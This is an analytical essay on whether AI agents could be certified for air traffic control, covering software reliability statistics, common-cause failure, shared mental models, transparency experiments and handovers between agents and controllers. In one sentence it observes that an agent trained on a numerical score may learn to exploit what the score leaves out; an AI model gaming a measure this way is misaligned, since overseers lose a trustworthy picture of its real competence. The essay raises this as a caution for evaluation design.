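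The bottom row covers accidents, which are much rarer than losses of separation because pilots, collision-avoidance systems and luck usually prevent a collision. EUROCONTROL's document gives no tolerable rate for losses of separation because it was still collecting the data to set one. The target also covers people, procedures and equipment together, so an agent would be allowed only a share of the risk.

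Software engineers have known about this limit for decades. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until one failed would take 114 years. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out.

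Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give a simple rule for a tester who starts with no idea how reliable a system is. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

*R* = *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*)

The system therefore has a 50 per cent chance of running without a fault for as long again as it already has. After 1.5 faultless hours, the chance of a faultless eight-hour shift is 16 per cent.

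A trainee's examination is just as short, but people trust it because colleges know how earlier trainees turned out. This knowledge works like extra hours of faultless observation added to *t*₀. If it is equivalent to 100,000 hours, a new controller has a 98.5 per cent chance of working 1,500 hours without a failure, and the hour and a half of examination hardly changes that number. The examination serves mainly to find candidates who are unlike those who succeeded before. An agent has no such predecessors, so nearly all the evidence about it has to come from the same hour and a half.

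Any successful AI agent would presumably keep receiving updates. Its developers can't easily rely on an earlier version's record, because a revision that fixes one fault may introduce a worse one. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to be confident in a fix seems to be a long run without failures after it.

Simulation offers a partial solution. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can establish very high reliability for a slow system if they can run it much faster than real time, though they put such systems outside the scope of their paper. An air traffic agent works more slowly than a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second. The radar data behind Project Bluebird's twin arrive every six seconds. At 50 times real speed, 1,000 computers could complete the testing in the bottom row of the table in 16 days, if the agent could keep up. At least one of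 Project Bluebird's agents had trouble planning fast enough even in real time.

Computing power would then matter less than realism. Nineteen million simulated hours show how an agent handles the situations the simulator produces, and the rare events that cause accidents are the hardest to reproduce. For Keane and colleagues, fidelity includes whether simulated flights are as varied as real ones, which is the right thing to check here. They currently aim to show that the twin is accurate, not that anything tested in it is safe.

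Someone also has to mark the results. A computer can count losses of separation, but instructors can't watch millions of hours to judge whether an agent ensured separation. Software could do part of that judging by repeatedly simulating what would happen if the agent gave no more instructions, as Project Bluebird's Mallard agent already does when it checks its own plans.

### The same fault in every sector

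These calculations treat each sector separately, but if one agent runs 20 sectors, a fault in it is present in all 20. Engineers call the result a common-cause failure. In August 2023, a flight plan containing two places with the same code stopped NATS's automatic flight-plan system. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and stopped within seconds. Staff had to enter plans by hand, and the disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers.

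Suppose 20 sectors meet the same unusual situation on one afternoon, and each controller has a 1 in 100 chance of mishandling it. If controllers err independently, the chance that two or more fail is 1.7 per cent, and the chance that all 20 fail is practically zero. Now suppose one agent runs every sector and has a 1 in 100 chance of containing a fault that this situation triggers. The average number of failures is the same, but the chance that all 20 sectors fail together is 1 per cent. A supervisor or a neighbouring controller can often step in when one sector fails, but not when 20 fail at once.

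Human errors are also partly correlated. Controllers at one centre went to similar colleges and use the same displays, and tiredness affects a whole night shift. But they notice different things and have different experience, so they seldom all fail in the same situation.

Running different agents in different sectors would help less than it seems. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written and tested them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. If 1 per cent of situations are hard, and two agents each fail in a tenth of those and in no others, each agent fails once in 1,000 situations. Independent agents with that failure rate would fail together once in a million situations,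 but these two would do so once in 10,000.

*Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, still finds clear evidence that diverse versions make a system somewhat more reliable than a single version does. Hawk and Falcon work in completely different ways, yet both failed on safety. That may be because the same traffic is hard for both, or because safety is the strictest part of the test.

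A shared agent does have an advantage over human controllers. If it runs in 100 sectors, it gains 100 hours of experience every hour. Its developers can correct a fault everywhere once they find it, whereas a controller's lesson from a near miss reaches colleagues slowly and incompletely.

### What human examinations do well

A failure still counts despite these objections. If instructors see an agent give an unsafe clearance, they have found a fault, whether or not the agent has common sense or has practised on the exercise. A human examination is therefore much better at ruling an agent out than at showing that it is ready. Sühr and colleagues complain that in many comparisons with people, the AI could hardly have done badly. MBT doesn't have this weakness, since both agents failed it.

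The examination also contains knowledge that nobody has managed to put into a formula. A simple count of losses of separation would have passed both agents on safety. Air traffic providers are looking for better measures too, and CANSO's *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026) calls for the industry to measure risk, not just compliance with separation standards.

Carvell and colleagues contrast their approach with the testing of driverless cars, which relies heavily on generating many scenarios. They argue that scenarios alone are not enough because good controlling is too hard to express in numbers. They still plan to develop numerical scores from instructors' judgements and use them to train agents. Those scores would need checking against new judgements, because an agent trained on a score may learn to exploit whatever the score leaves out.

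Human standards also let assessors compare agents whose internal workings are completely different. A planning grade means the same kind of thing for a set of rules, an optimiser or a neural network, because the instructor judges the traffic and not the method. However, the stable rankings that Sühr and colleagues describe hold only among models trained on the same data, so the order of two very different agents might change with the exercises.

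Developers get usable criticism as well, such as the comments that guided Hawk's revision.

Hwang and colleagues add that claims of competence are more credible when they are based on a standard the profession already enforces. Developers can't change the NRC's pass mark to suit their product, as they could with a test they wrote themselves.

### The same, a higher or a different standard

One argument for holding people and machines to the same standard is that a higher standard for machines might keep out a machine that is safer than the people it would replace. Littlewood and Strigini make a similar point about surgery, which goes wrong often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the danger. The argument is weaker in air traffic control, where accidents are so rare that an agent would have to be extraordinarily good to improve on the record.

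The case for a higher standard rests mostly on common-cause failure. One controller's bad habit affects one position at a time, so a regulator can accept a higher chance of it than of a fault that affects every sector. Littlewood and Strigini also think it is unreasonable to exempt software from numerical targets when engineers set them for everything else. A defender of equal treatment could point out that no controller has to prove a personal failure rate. But decades of records show how often controllers as a group contribute to accidents, and no such records exist for agents.

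Sühr and colleagues want different tests altogether, designed around the ways AI systems vary. They suggest methods that are possible only with software, such as changing one detail of a question and giving it to the same model again. They also list problems researchers must solve first, including what should count as a single candidate. An agent running in 20 sectors could be one candidate or 20, and common-cause failure is a strong reason to treat it as one. Until such tests exist, regulators who gave up human examinations would have to rely on simpler measures, such as counts of separation losses.

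Much of this dispute comes from using "standard" to mean both the level of safety and the test. Agents and people can share a target for accidents but need different evidence that they meet it. The human examination is a sensible first test for an agent because failure is informative and easy to discover. An agent that passes should then face altered exercises, faulty data and very long simulated runs, which human trainees need less. The *Quantitative Safety Levels* article notes that international guidance lets assessors rely on operational judgement when they can't express the acceptable level of safety in numbers. Assessors would have little past experience on which to base that judgement for an agent.

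Agents could also change how well the human examination reflects the job. *When the Target Domain Changes* (2026) raises this problem for English tests. Students take the tests without help, then go to universities where they read and write with AI. The paper concludes that nobody can tell how far the tests now fall short without new evidence about what students do, but it doesn't conclude that the tests are invalid. Controllers who share a sector with an agent would be in a similar position. They would have qualified by controlling all the traffic themselves, and would then spend their shifts following the decisions of software that controls part of it.

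## Can a person and an agent share a mental model?

A controller who works alongside an agent has to keep predicting what it will do next. Members of good human crews predict one another's actions with very little talk. Psychologists attribute this to a shared mental model, which is overlapping knowledge of the task, the situation and each other.

Cannon-Bowers, Salas and Converse set out the idea of shared mental models in 1993 to explain how expert teams coordinate when they have no time to discuss a plan. Each member uses a simplified picture of how things work to explain events and anticipate what comes next. The picture covers the equipment, the task, how the team works together and each teammate's habits.

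When a flight at 35,000 feet has to descend through the path of another at 33,000, the two controllers on the sector use three kinds of knowledge. From knowledge of the task, both know how quickly a jet of that type usually descends. From knowledge of the teammate, the planning controller knows that the other controller likes to start descents early. These two kinds last for years, but knowledge of the situation, such as that the lower aircraft is two minutes late today, is out of date almost at once.

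Knowledge of the situation is usually called situation awareness. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three levels: noticing what matters, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen. Team members don't all need to know the same things, but their understanding must be compatible enough for them to act together. The two controllers may both see the aircraft and recognise the conflict, yet expect different solutions. One might then offer the next sector a height that the other is about to use.

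### Agreeing and being right

Researchers often measure a mental model by asking people to rate how strongly things are related. They correlate two teammates' ratings to measure how similar their models are, and correlate a teammate's ratings with an expert's to measure how accurate the teammate's model is.

Suppose two controllers work with an optimiser designed to keep routes short. Each controller rates, from 1 to 5, how much each of four considerations affects which aircraft the optimiser turns. The software's designers supply the correct ratings.

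| Consideration | Controller 1 | Controller 2 | Designers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping flights on one route in line | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Extra distance flown | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Number of other flights to replan | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Passing behind the other aircraft | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The two controllers' ratings correlate at 0.9 with each other, but at −0.9 and −0.8 with the designers'. Both controllers assume the software thinks like a controller, so both will look for the turn in the wrong place. Because they agree, neither has reason to question the other.

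The evidence that shared models help comes mainly from human teams. Mathieu and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of students fly combat missions on a desktop simulator. Pairs with more similar models of the task, or of the team, worked together better and performed better. The gain in performance seemed to come entirely from better teamwork. With only 56 pairs, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.6.

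DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 65 studies of team cognition, which includes shared mental models and knowledge of who knows what. Team cognition had a correlation of about 0.4 with both teamwork and performance. This is fairly strong for psychology, but it explains only about 16 per cent of the variation in performance. Some of the correlation may also arise because teams that work well together have more chance to develop similar models.

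### What an agent could share

To test whether a controller and an agent share a mental model, checking whether each correctly predicts the other's next instruction is more useful than giving them a questionnaire. Hawk, Project Bluebird's rule-based agent, cannot fill in a questionnaire. A language model could, but its answers might not match its behaviour.

Lou and colleagues doubt that the usual way of building a shared model will work with the newest agents. When a human colleague does something unexpected, the others ask why and adjust their expectations, so their models converge. This depends on the colleague staying much the same. An agent may revise its plan halfway through, give a fluent explanation with little basis, or behave differently after an update.

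Their argument is conceptual and mostly concerns agents built on language models, but parts of it apply to simpler ones. Falcon, Project Bluebird's optimiser, can replan a whole group of flights when a new one gets in their way, so a controller's understanding of the old plan may become useless. Between Hawk's two examinations, its developers changed how early it moves aircraft, so a controller who had learned to predict the January version would have had to learn again in August.

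Researchers disagree about how much an agent needs to share, and some think it needs a model of the person. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes one design framework in which the machine must understand its operator as well as explain itself. An agent that predicted that a controller was about to turn one aircraft might hold back another aircraft's climb if it depended on the first keeping its course. But the controller would then have to predict the actions of an agent that was trying to predict theirs, and an agent that adapts to each person behaves differently with each one.

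The coactive design approach of Matthew Johnson and colleagues requires less than a shared mental model. The person must be able to observe what the agent is doing, predict what it will do and direct it to do something else. The agent can meet these requirements without a detailed model of the person, and an examiner can test each one. Evidence for the approach is thin, though. Van de Merwe and colleagues found 17 suitable experiments on transparency published up to January 2021, and none tested the coactive design model.

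Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, thinks software should be a powerful tool under human control, not a "teammate", because only people can take responsibility for the result. A good tool can even be invisible to its user. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) gives the example of a car's electronic stability control, which corrects skids without telling the driver how.

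They also describe what happened when Boeing took this approach with the 737 MAX. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose more likely to pitch up too far. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down automatically, but left it out of the pilots' manual and conversion training. On two flights, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and both aircraft crashed as the pilots fought a system they could not understand.

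The pilots needed to know what that software would do, and calling it a tool would not have helped them. Shneiderman's objection is a good one about responsibility, but operators still need to predict what an agent will do. Being observable, predictable and directable seems the right minimum for an agent in a control room. Designers who also want the agent to model the controller should have to show that this helps controllers predict the agent better.

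### Advice that matches the controller's own method

Software can be easier to work with when it solves problems the way its user would. Researchers call this strategic conformance. The full definition covers both the solution and the reasoning behind it, but experiments have mostly matched the solution.

In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), 16 professional controllers received advice on resolving conflicts. Some of the advice was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted these replays more often than the other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster. They still rejected a quarter of the replays, believing that the advice came from a machine.

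The same researchers, Westin, Borst and Hilburn, tried to find out why in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, each solved the same simulated conflict four times. Two aircraft were converging at right angles, and the controllers could not change their height. Seven controllers consistently turned one aircraft behind the other, four consistently turned it in front, and three did each twice. Some controllers may therefore have rejected their own solutions because they don't always solve a conflict the same way.

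The trainees then received advice in their own style or in a colleague's. They accepted 14 of 18 pieces of advice in their own style (77.8 per cent) and 12 of 18 in a colleague's (66.7 per cent), which was not a significant difference. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of their 20 pieces of advice, so their choices showed almost nothing about the effect of style.

Westin, Borst and colleagues report a larger test from the MAHALO project in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. It used data from 18 controllers in Italy and 14 in Sweden. They first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, an agent managed the routine traffic and advised them on two of the same conflicts, nine times each. The advice followed the controller's own preferences, the group's preferences or an optimiser that ignored both. The display showed the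 proposed heading as a line, added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or added both the diagram and a written explanation.

In one Italian scenario, the controllers agreed more with the optimiser than with the advice meant to match their style. In one Swedish scenario, they agreed least with the optimiser, and in the other, least with the group's advice. Much of the inconsistency probably comes from how the researchers built the advice. They had too few examples to train a reliable model of each controller, so they worked out personal styles by hand from six solutions to each conflict. Most controllers had varied their solutions. The optimiser also behaved differently in the two countries, advising early and targeting about 7 nautical miles between aircraft in Italy, but advising late and targeting over 10 in Sweden.

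Preferred distance explained more, as controllers tended to respond better to the optimiser's advice when its target was close to their usual margin. In one Italian condition, the half of the group whose margins were closer to the target typically left the advised distance unchanged, while the other half changed it by 2.6 miles. If the researchers compared these halves on all seven measures in every combination of site, scenario and display, they made 84 comparisons. They report 11 significant differences, and chance alone would produce about four. The general pattern is probably real, but no single result is very reliable.

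More explanation didn't significantly improve the controllers' responses overall, and if anything made them slightly worse. This isn't necessarily a failure because, as Westin and colleagues point out, transparency should help people understand advice, and understanding may lead them to reject it. For example, a controller who can see that the software is aiming for 7 miles can decide that 7 is too few.

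An agent that matches each controller's style could also weaken the wider team's shared mental model. If it turns one aircraft behind another for one controller and in front for the next, whoever takes over the sector has to work out whose habits the agent is following. Taught techniques avoid this problem because every controller knows them.

### Transparency in the Halden simulator

The best transparency experiments with licensed reactor crews come from Halden in Norway, which has a full-scope simulator of a nuclear control room. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three of them in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*.

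The first two experiments made local automation more visible by displaying its activity next to the component concerned. This automation included controllers that regulate temperature or pressure and interlocks that block unsafe actions. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, crews with this information responded faster to upsets, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, operators also heard spoken messages explaining what had failed and why, and they rated their own situation awareness higher. Situation awareness had not improved in the first experiment, where operators learned only what had failed.

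The third experiment tested something much closer to an agent. Automation took the plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power, and the crew stepped in when something failed. Two extra displays showed which step the automation was carrying out, what it had done and what the crew needed to do. The displays did not clearly improve goals achieved, situation awareness or workload. Crews with the displays noticed fewer deviations in the plant and checked its condition less often.

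Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to agents. That is fair, but besides changing the kind of automation, the third experiment moved the information to separate screens, so operators had to look away from the plant displays to read it. The operators were also new to automation that ran the whole plant, as Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) note in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*. People build mental models through practice, and a display can't fully replace that practice in a few sessions.

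Van de Merwe and colleagues are more optimistic and see a general trend towards better awareness and performance. But 12 of their 17 experiments used students or other non-experts, and eight relied on the same framework, in which an agent shows its current state, its reasoning and its predictions. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the tests of that framework and found the evidence too inconsistent to validate it. For a reactor control room, the Halden result deserves more weight than the average of the other studies.

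Even a correct mental model may not be enough. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) lists operators misunderstanding the automation's logic or goals as one way automation fails. It separately lists automation so complex that people struggle to operate it even with good training and an adequate mental model.

### Sharing the problem instead of the reasoning

Some air traffic tools show the controller which actions are possible but not the software's reasoning. A "solution space" display marks headings or routes in red if they would bring an aircraft into conflict, and the controller chooses from the rest. Eurocontrol's Maastricht centre introduced a display of this kind in 2024.

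Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) use the same picture to plan whole routes in *Solution space path planning*. Their algorithm finds every point on a grid that the aircraft can reach in a straight line without too sharp a turn or a conflict. It picks the most promising point and repeats the search from there until it reaches the exit. A controller could in principle inspect each step. The faster version takes about 3 milliseconds per route in a Dutch sector, so a controller could also test alternative routes and see the results at once.

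In principle, this makes the software easy to observe and direct. Zou and colleagues distinguish a method that people can inspect from one that they actually understand, and they ran no study to test whether controllers understand the method.

Kent and colleagues took a different approach with Mallard, the later Project Bluebird agent that simulates its plans before acting. They designed it to link every instruction to a manoeuvre and a condition that triggers it. For example, it might turn an aircraft back once another is more than 5 miles away. If the display shows that condition in advance, the controller can watch the distance grow and know when the turn will come. A record read only afterwards would explain the turn but not help the controller predict it. Mallard also reconsiders its plans every few seconds, so the controller would need to see when a condition had changed.

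### Does a taught technique make an agent predictable?

Requiring an agent to pass a human course might seem to solve much of this problem. Controllers learn a common set of techniques, and the agent must use them well enough to satisfy an instructor. Its colleagues know the same techniques, so they should be able to predict what it will do.

Hawk's techniques were more recognisable than Falcon's, so it is reasonable to expect Hawk to be easier to predict too. Carvell and colleagues don't make this argument outright, and they did not test it.

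The argument is weakest where it assumes that someone who can recognise a technique can also predict it. An instructor can see a turn and recognise it as a good way to separate two aircraft, but a colleague has to know beforehand which aircraft will turn, which way and when. All 14 participants in the Swedish study had trained as controllers, yet they split between passing behind and passing in front. Always guessing "behind" would have been right only about six times in ten. Prediction is probably harder in a real sector, where controllers can also use climbs and descents. However, most of the 14 were trainees from approach control, and experienced en route controllers from one college might make more similar choices.

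People also learn how a particular colleague departs from what the college taught, such as who leaves wide margins and who gets flustered in bad weather. An agent's departures may follow no familiar pattern, as with Hawk's needless caution when one aircraft slowly catches up with another. If an agent looks like a well-trained colleague most of the time, these departures could surprise the controller more, because the controller would expect a colleague's judgement as well as a colleague's technique.

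The argument is strongest on ensured separation. If a controller always ensures separation, a colleague doesn't need to predict the controller's next instruction exactly, because the aircraft will stay apart even if the instruction comes late or not at all. The same would be true if the controller were an agent. But Hawk and Falcon both failed this part of the course, so colleagues can't yet rely on either of them to ensure separation.

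Researchers could easily test predictability directly, because Project Bluebird can already replay recorded exercises by trainees and by agents. They could show controllers these replays without saying which were which, pause at random moments, and ask which aircraft would receive the next instruction, what it would be, and roughly when. Hiding the source matters because, in a small part of the Swedish study, controllers rated advice as closer to their own method when they thought it came from a person, even though the solutions were the same.

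The score should be the improvement over a simple guess, such as always expecting a climb. The replays should include unusual events, like a blocked radio frequency or a pilot who turns the wrong way, because an agent that follows standard procedure would score too well on ordinary traffic alone. Repeating the test after a few days' practice would show whether controllers learn the agent's habits, and repeating it after a software update would show how much they have to relearn. If the agent's designers claim that it can predict the controller, a separate live exercise could test that.

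With about 385 predictions per agent, a study would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 per cent and 50 per cent accuracy. Twenty controllers making 20 predictions each would supply that many, though a careful study would use more people because one person's predictions tend to resemble each other.

It would take more than two agents to show that those with better examination grades are more predictable. If the two were unrelated, the agent with the better grades would still have an even chance of being the more predictable one. With five agents, the chance of all of them ranking in the same order on both tests would be 1 in 120.

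## What happens when control passes between agent and person?

A controller who can predict an agent must also be able to take over from it. Handover is the transfer of responsibility for control between two people or between a person and an agent. Control-room staff hand over to each other several times a day, and their experience shows how much the person taking over has to learn before they can take control safely.

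### How people relieve each other

The FAA's *Standard Operating Practice (SOP) for the Transfer of Position Responsibility* (2014) divides a handover between air traffic controllers into four steps. The incoming controller reads the notices about equipment and conditions, watches the traffic and listens to the radio. The outgoing controller then explains anything unusual, goes through the traffic and answers questions. Next, the incoming controller states that they have taken responsibility, and the outgoing controller notes the time. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to check that they left nothing out of the briefing and that the incoming controller doesn't need help.

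In the United States, the outgoing and incoming air traffic controllers share responsibility for the briefing equally. In Britain, the CAA's *CAP 493* (2025) makes the outgoing controller responsible for its accuracy, but warns the incoming controller to expect errors and omissions, and to accept the position only when "completely satisfied" that they understand the situation.

NATS has a checklist called PRAWNS: pressure, runways, airports or adjacent sectors, weather, non-standard information, and strips. For the last item, the outgoing controller matches each flight strip to an aircraft on the radar.

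At a shift change, a reactor crew mainly passes on the state of the equipment. At Three Mile Island, two valves on the emergency water supply were shut when the accident began, probably since a test two days earlier. Several crews had taken over in that time without noticing. The NRC then required a signed checklist at each change of shift. The incoming operators confirm that critical readings are within limits and that the safety systems are ready. They also note which equipment is out of service and how much longer the plant may run without it.

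### The first minutes after a handover

NATS studied its handovers in London in 1999, after an earlier analysis found a disproportionate number of errors at the start of shifts. Fassert and Bezzina's *Study Report on Factors Affecting Handovers* (2007) gives the results. The average handover took 25 seconds and followed no set form. Controllers thought they needed about two minutes to get a full picture of the traffic, but video recordings showed that most senior controllers took 3.26 minutes on average.

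When NATS tried PRAWNS the following year, the average handover lengthened to 45 seconds. Newcomers asked more questions, and controllers passed on fewer incomplete plans. Serious incidents linked to handovers also fell, though the trial lasted only four months.

A handover can go wrong even in light traffic. A Portuguese controller told Fassert and Bezzina that he had taken over just two aircraft while chatting about football with the outgoing controller, his former instructor, and had asked no questions. One aircraft then turned to avoid bad weather, and the other had not reached its cleared height. He faced a loss of separation seconds after taking over.

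American records show a similar concentration of errors, but it is harder to interpret. Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough (2008), in *En Route Operational Errors*, cite an analysis that found 15 to 18 per cent of controllers' errors in each of the first three ten-minute periods after a handover. They note that this could reflect how long controllers stay at a position. Every spell of work includes a first ten minutes, but fewer last long enough to include a ninth ten-minute period. If the risk never changed, the first ten minutes would contain a share of errors equal to ten minutes divided by the average length of a spell. For spells averaging an hour, that share would be 17 per cent, so these figures alone don't show that handovers are dangerous.

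The details of individual errors are more useful, though investigators seldom recorded them. They linked 455 en route errors over three years to the briefing but noted what had gone wrong with it in only 37 cases. Among those in the first ten minutes, they listed a failure to use information from the briefing nine times and an incomplete briefing five times. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent could give a perfect briefing in a second and still leave the controller unready.

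### To the agent and back

When a controller makes a planned handover to an agent, the agent already has every aircraft's position, height and recorded clearance, but it lacks any information that nobody recorded. For example, the controller may have promised the next sector by telephone that a flight will arrive low, or noticed that one pilot keeps mishearing instructions. The controller needs a way to enter this information, and should stay long enough to see whether the agent's first instructions fit the plan.

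They must also be clear about who controls each aircraft. Fassert and Bezzina describe a French incident in which a newcomer saw a conflict but assumed that the outgoing controller, an old friend, had dealt with it. Project Bluebird's simulator lets a controller take a few aircraft back from an agent and leave it the rest, and a controller who did this could make the same mistake.

A planned handover from an agent to a person can be easier than one between people. French trainers teach outgoing controllers to leave a "clean" situation by choosing a suitable moment and preparing the traffic so it is easy to explain. Controllers sometimes skip this because they are in a hurry to leave. An agent could do it every time and keep controlling until the person was ready.

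A busy air traffic sector has two controllers, and *Handover/Takeover of Operational ATC Working Positions/Responses*, on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, advises against replacing both at once where possible. If an agent did both jobs, it would hand both over together, and nobody in the room would remember the last half hour. Keeping one person in the planning role would avoid this.

MBT tests neither kind of planned transfer. An agent must pass each flight to the next sector on time and at the agreed height, but it never has to give another agency a radar handover.

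A controller who takes over suddenly after a failure gets no briefing and may also have to work out whether the agent's last few instructions were sound. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ranks three ways in which human oversight can reduce harm. Handover is the least demanding, followed by detecting the machine's errors and then by working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone. That order makes sense if the agent reports its own failure. Otherwise, the controller has to detect the error before taking over, with little time to do both.

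### Three minutes and forty seconds

Suppose two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same height, 60 nautical miles apart and each at 450 knots. The agent that was going to turn one of them has stopped working. The aircraft close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they reach the 5-mile separation minimum in 3 minutes 40 seconds.

The controller has much less time than that. If one aircraft turns 30 degrees, it will pass 5 miles from the other only if it turns while they are still 19.3 miles apart (5 divided by the sine of 15 degrees). A jet at this speed, banked at 25 degrees, turns by only about 1.1 degrees a second, so the pilot must start about 14 seconds earlier still. The 220 seconds might divide like this:

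| Step | Seconds | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the conflict | 100 | An alarm that sounds two minutes before the minimum |
| Understanding it and deciding what to do | 31 | The time left over |
| Giving the instruction and hearing it read back | 8 | Assumption |
| Pilot starting the turn | 10 | Assumption |
| Turning and moving far enough apart | 71 | Geometry |

The first row applies to a controller who relies on the conflict alert on the radar display, which typically predicts conflicts about two minutes ahead. That leaves half a minute to understand the problem and choose a turn that doesn't endanger a third aircraft.

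Even a controller who noticed at once that the agent had stopped would have only 2 minutes 11 seconds to understand the situation and decide what to do. That is about a minute less than the 3.26 minutes the London controllers took to get the full picture, even with a briefing.

Other manoeuvres allow a later start. The controller could begin speaking as late as 2 minutes 44 seconds after the agent stopped if turning both aircraft 30 degrees to the right, or 2 minutes 42 seconds if sending one aircraft down at 1,500 feet a minute, provided the height below were free. Neither would be possible after 3.26 minutes.

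An experienced controller doesn't need the full picture to separate two aircraft, and would probably spot a head-on conflict within seconds of looking. But acting on part of the picture is risky, because the quickest turn may lead towards an aircraft the controller hasn't considered. Project Bluebird appears to have published no measurements of how quickly controllers can take over from its agents, so it is unclear which problem would be more common.

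### Out of the loop

The more generous budget assumes that the controller is paying attention when the agent stops. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge gave reasons to doubt this. Designers automate what they can and leave operators to watch for failures and handle the hardest situations, but even a motivated person can't stay attentive to a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge also noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone who suddenly has to take over from a machine has no time to do.

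People who have been watching automation are less able to take over than people who have been doing the work, which Endsley and Kiris (1995) called the out-of-the-loop performance problem. In their experiment, participants made navigation decisions with varying amounts of help from an expert system, which then failed. Those who had left the decisions entirely to the system took longer to decide for themselves. They had seen the relevant information but understood it less well. The effect was smaller when participants had kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

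Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) found a related effect in experienced air traffic controllers using software that warned of conflicts. When the software was reliable, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload. When it was imperfect, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than controllers without it. The software only gave warnings, so the controllers still chose every instruction. If an agent had issued the instructions, they would have had even less reason to study the traffic.

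Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. More automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but it also reduced situation awareness and made performance worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action, and an agent both selects actions and carries them out.

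### The evidence from nuclear simulators

Few of those 18 experiments put professional operators in realistic conditions. Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four nuclear simulator experiments and found little sign of the effect.

In the Halden experiment, automation started up a reactor while the crew watched. Reviewers picked out 17 episodes in which the crew had probably lost track, but after closer analysis Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses in performance had not occurred. In another study, they tried to rank six scenarios by how automated each was, and found that they could get almost any ranking by changing the formula. This is a serious problem for a theory that predicts performance from the degree of automation.

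The other two experiments varied how much of a written procedure the software carried out. In a French simulator, automation made routine work more efficient and had no measurable effect on how participants handled failures. But most participants were engineers working alone rather than licensed crews.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) discuss the last experiment, at Halden, in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. The operators' measured situation awareness improved with more automation, although they reported more out-of-the-loop problems. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers" of complex systems.

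In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA is the degree of automation), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues object that the failure tested was a valve stuck open in the plant, while the procedure software kept working. Software that helps people manage faults could well improve their response to a stuck valve, but this doesn't show what they would do if the software gave them a wrong step. Wickens and colleagues add that the awareness test measured whether operators knew which readings were important, but not whether they knew what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

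They also doubt that eight crews were enough. If each crew worked at two levels of automation, the experiment would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences.

The objection about the valve is the strongest one for anyone planning to take over from an agent. Jamieson and Skraaning's evidence suggests that trained crews can stay alert enough to deal with faulty equipment while the automation is working, which is reassuring for a reactor. It doesn't show that crews could take over when the automation itself fails. In a table of realistic experiments, Jamieson and Skraaning also enter zeros for Metzger and Parasuraman's study under all six headings, including performance after a failure, which is hard to reconcile with the missed conflict. That study used experienced controllers and software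 that made a mistake, so it deserves more weight than the nuclear results for an air traffic sector.

### Leaving traffic that can wait

The controller has more time to take over if the agent has already ensured separation. In the example above, the agent would have put the two aircraft at different heights before they came within 60 miles of each other. If it then stopped, the controller could take the full 3.26 minutes to study the traffic, and at worst a flight would leave the sector at the wrong height.

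This is probably the best reason for examiners to insist on ensured separation. It protects against any failure of the agent, whatever the cause, because the agent has already put the protection in place. It also helps a controller who has lost the picture, since keeping the aircraft apart doesn't depend on how quickly they recover it.

Hawk doesn't yet provide this protection reliably. It failed to ensure separation six times, probably over 90 minutes. If each failure left aircraft dependent on a further instruction for two minutes, that would total 12 of the 90 minutes. An agent that stopped at a random moment would then have about a 13 per cent chance of leaving the controller with a deadline for giving that instruction.

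Even perfect separation between aircraft would not last indefinitely, because new flights keep arriving. If 40 aircraft an hour enter the sector, two more will arrive while the controller is still building a mental picture of the traffic. Neighbouring sectors therefore need to know at once when an agent fails, so that they can hold traffic back.

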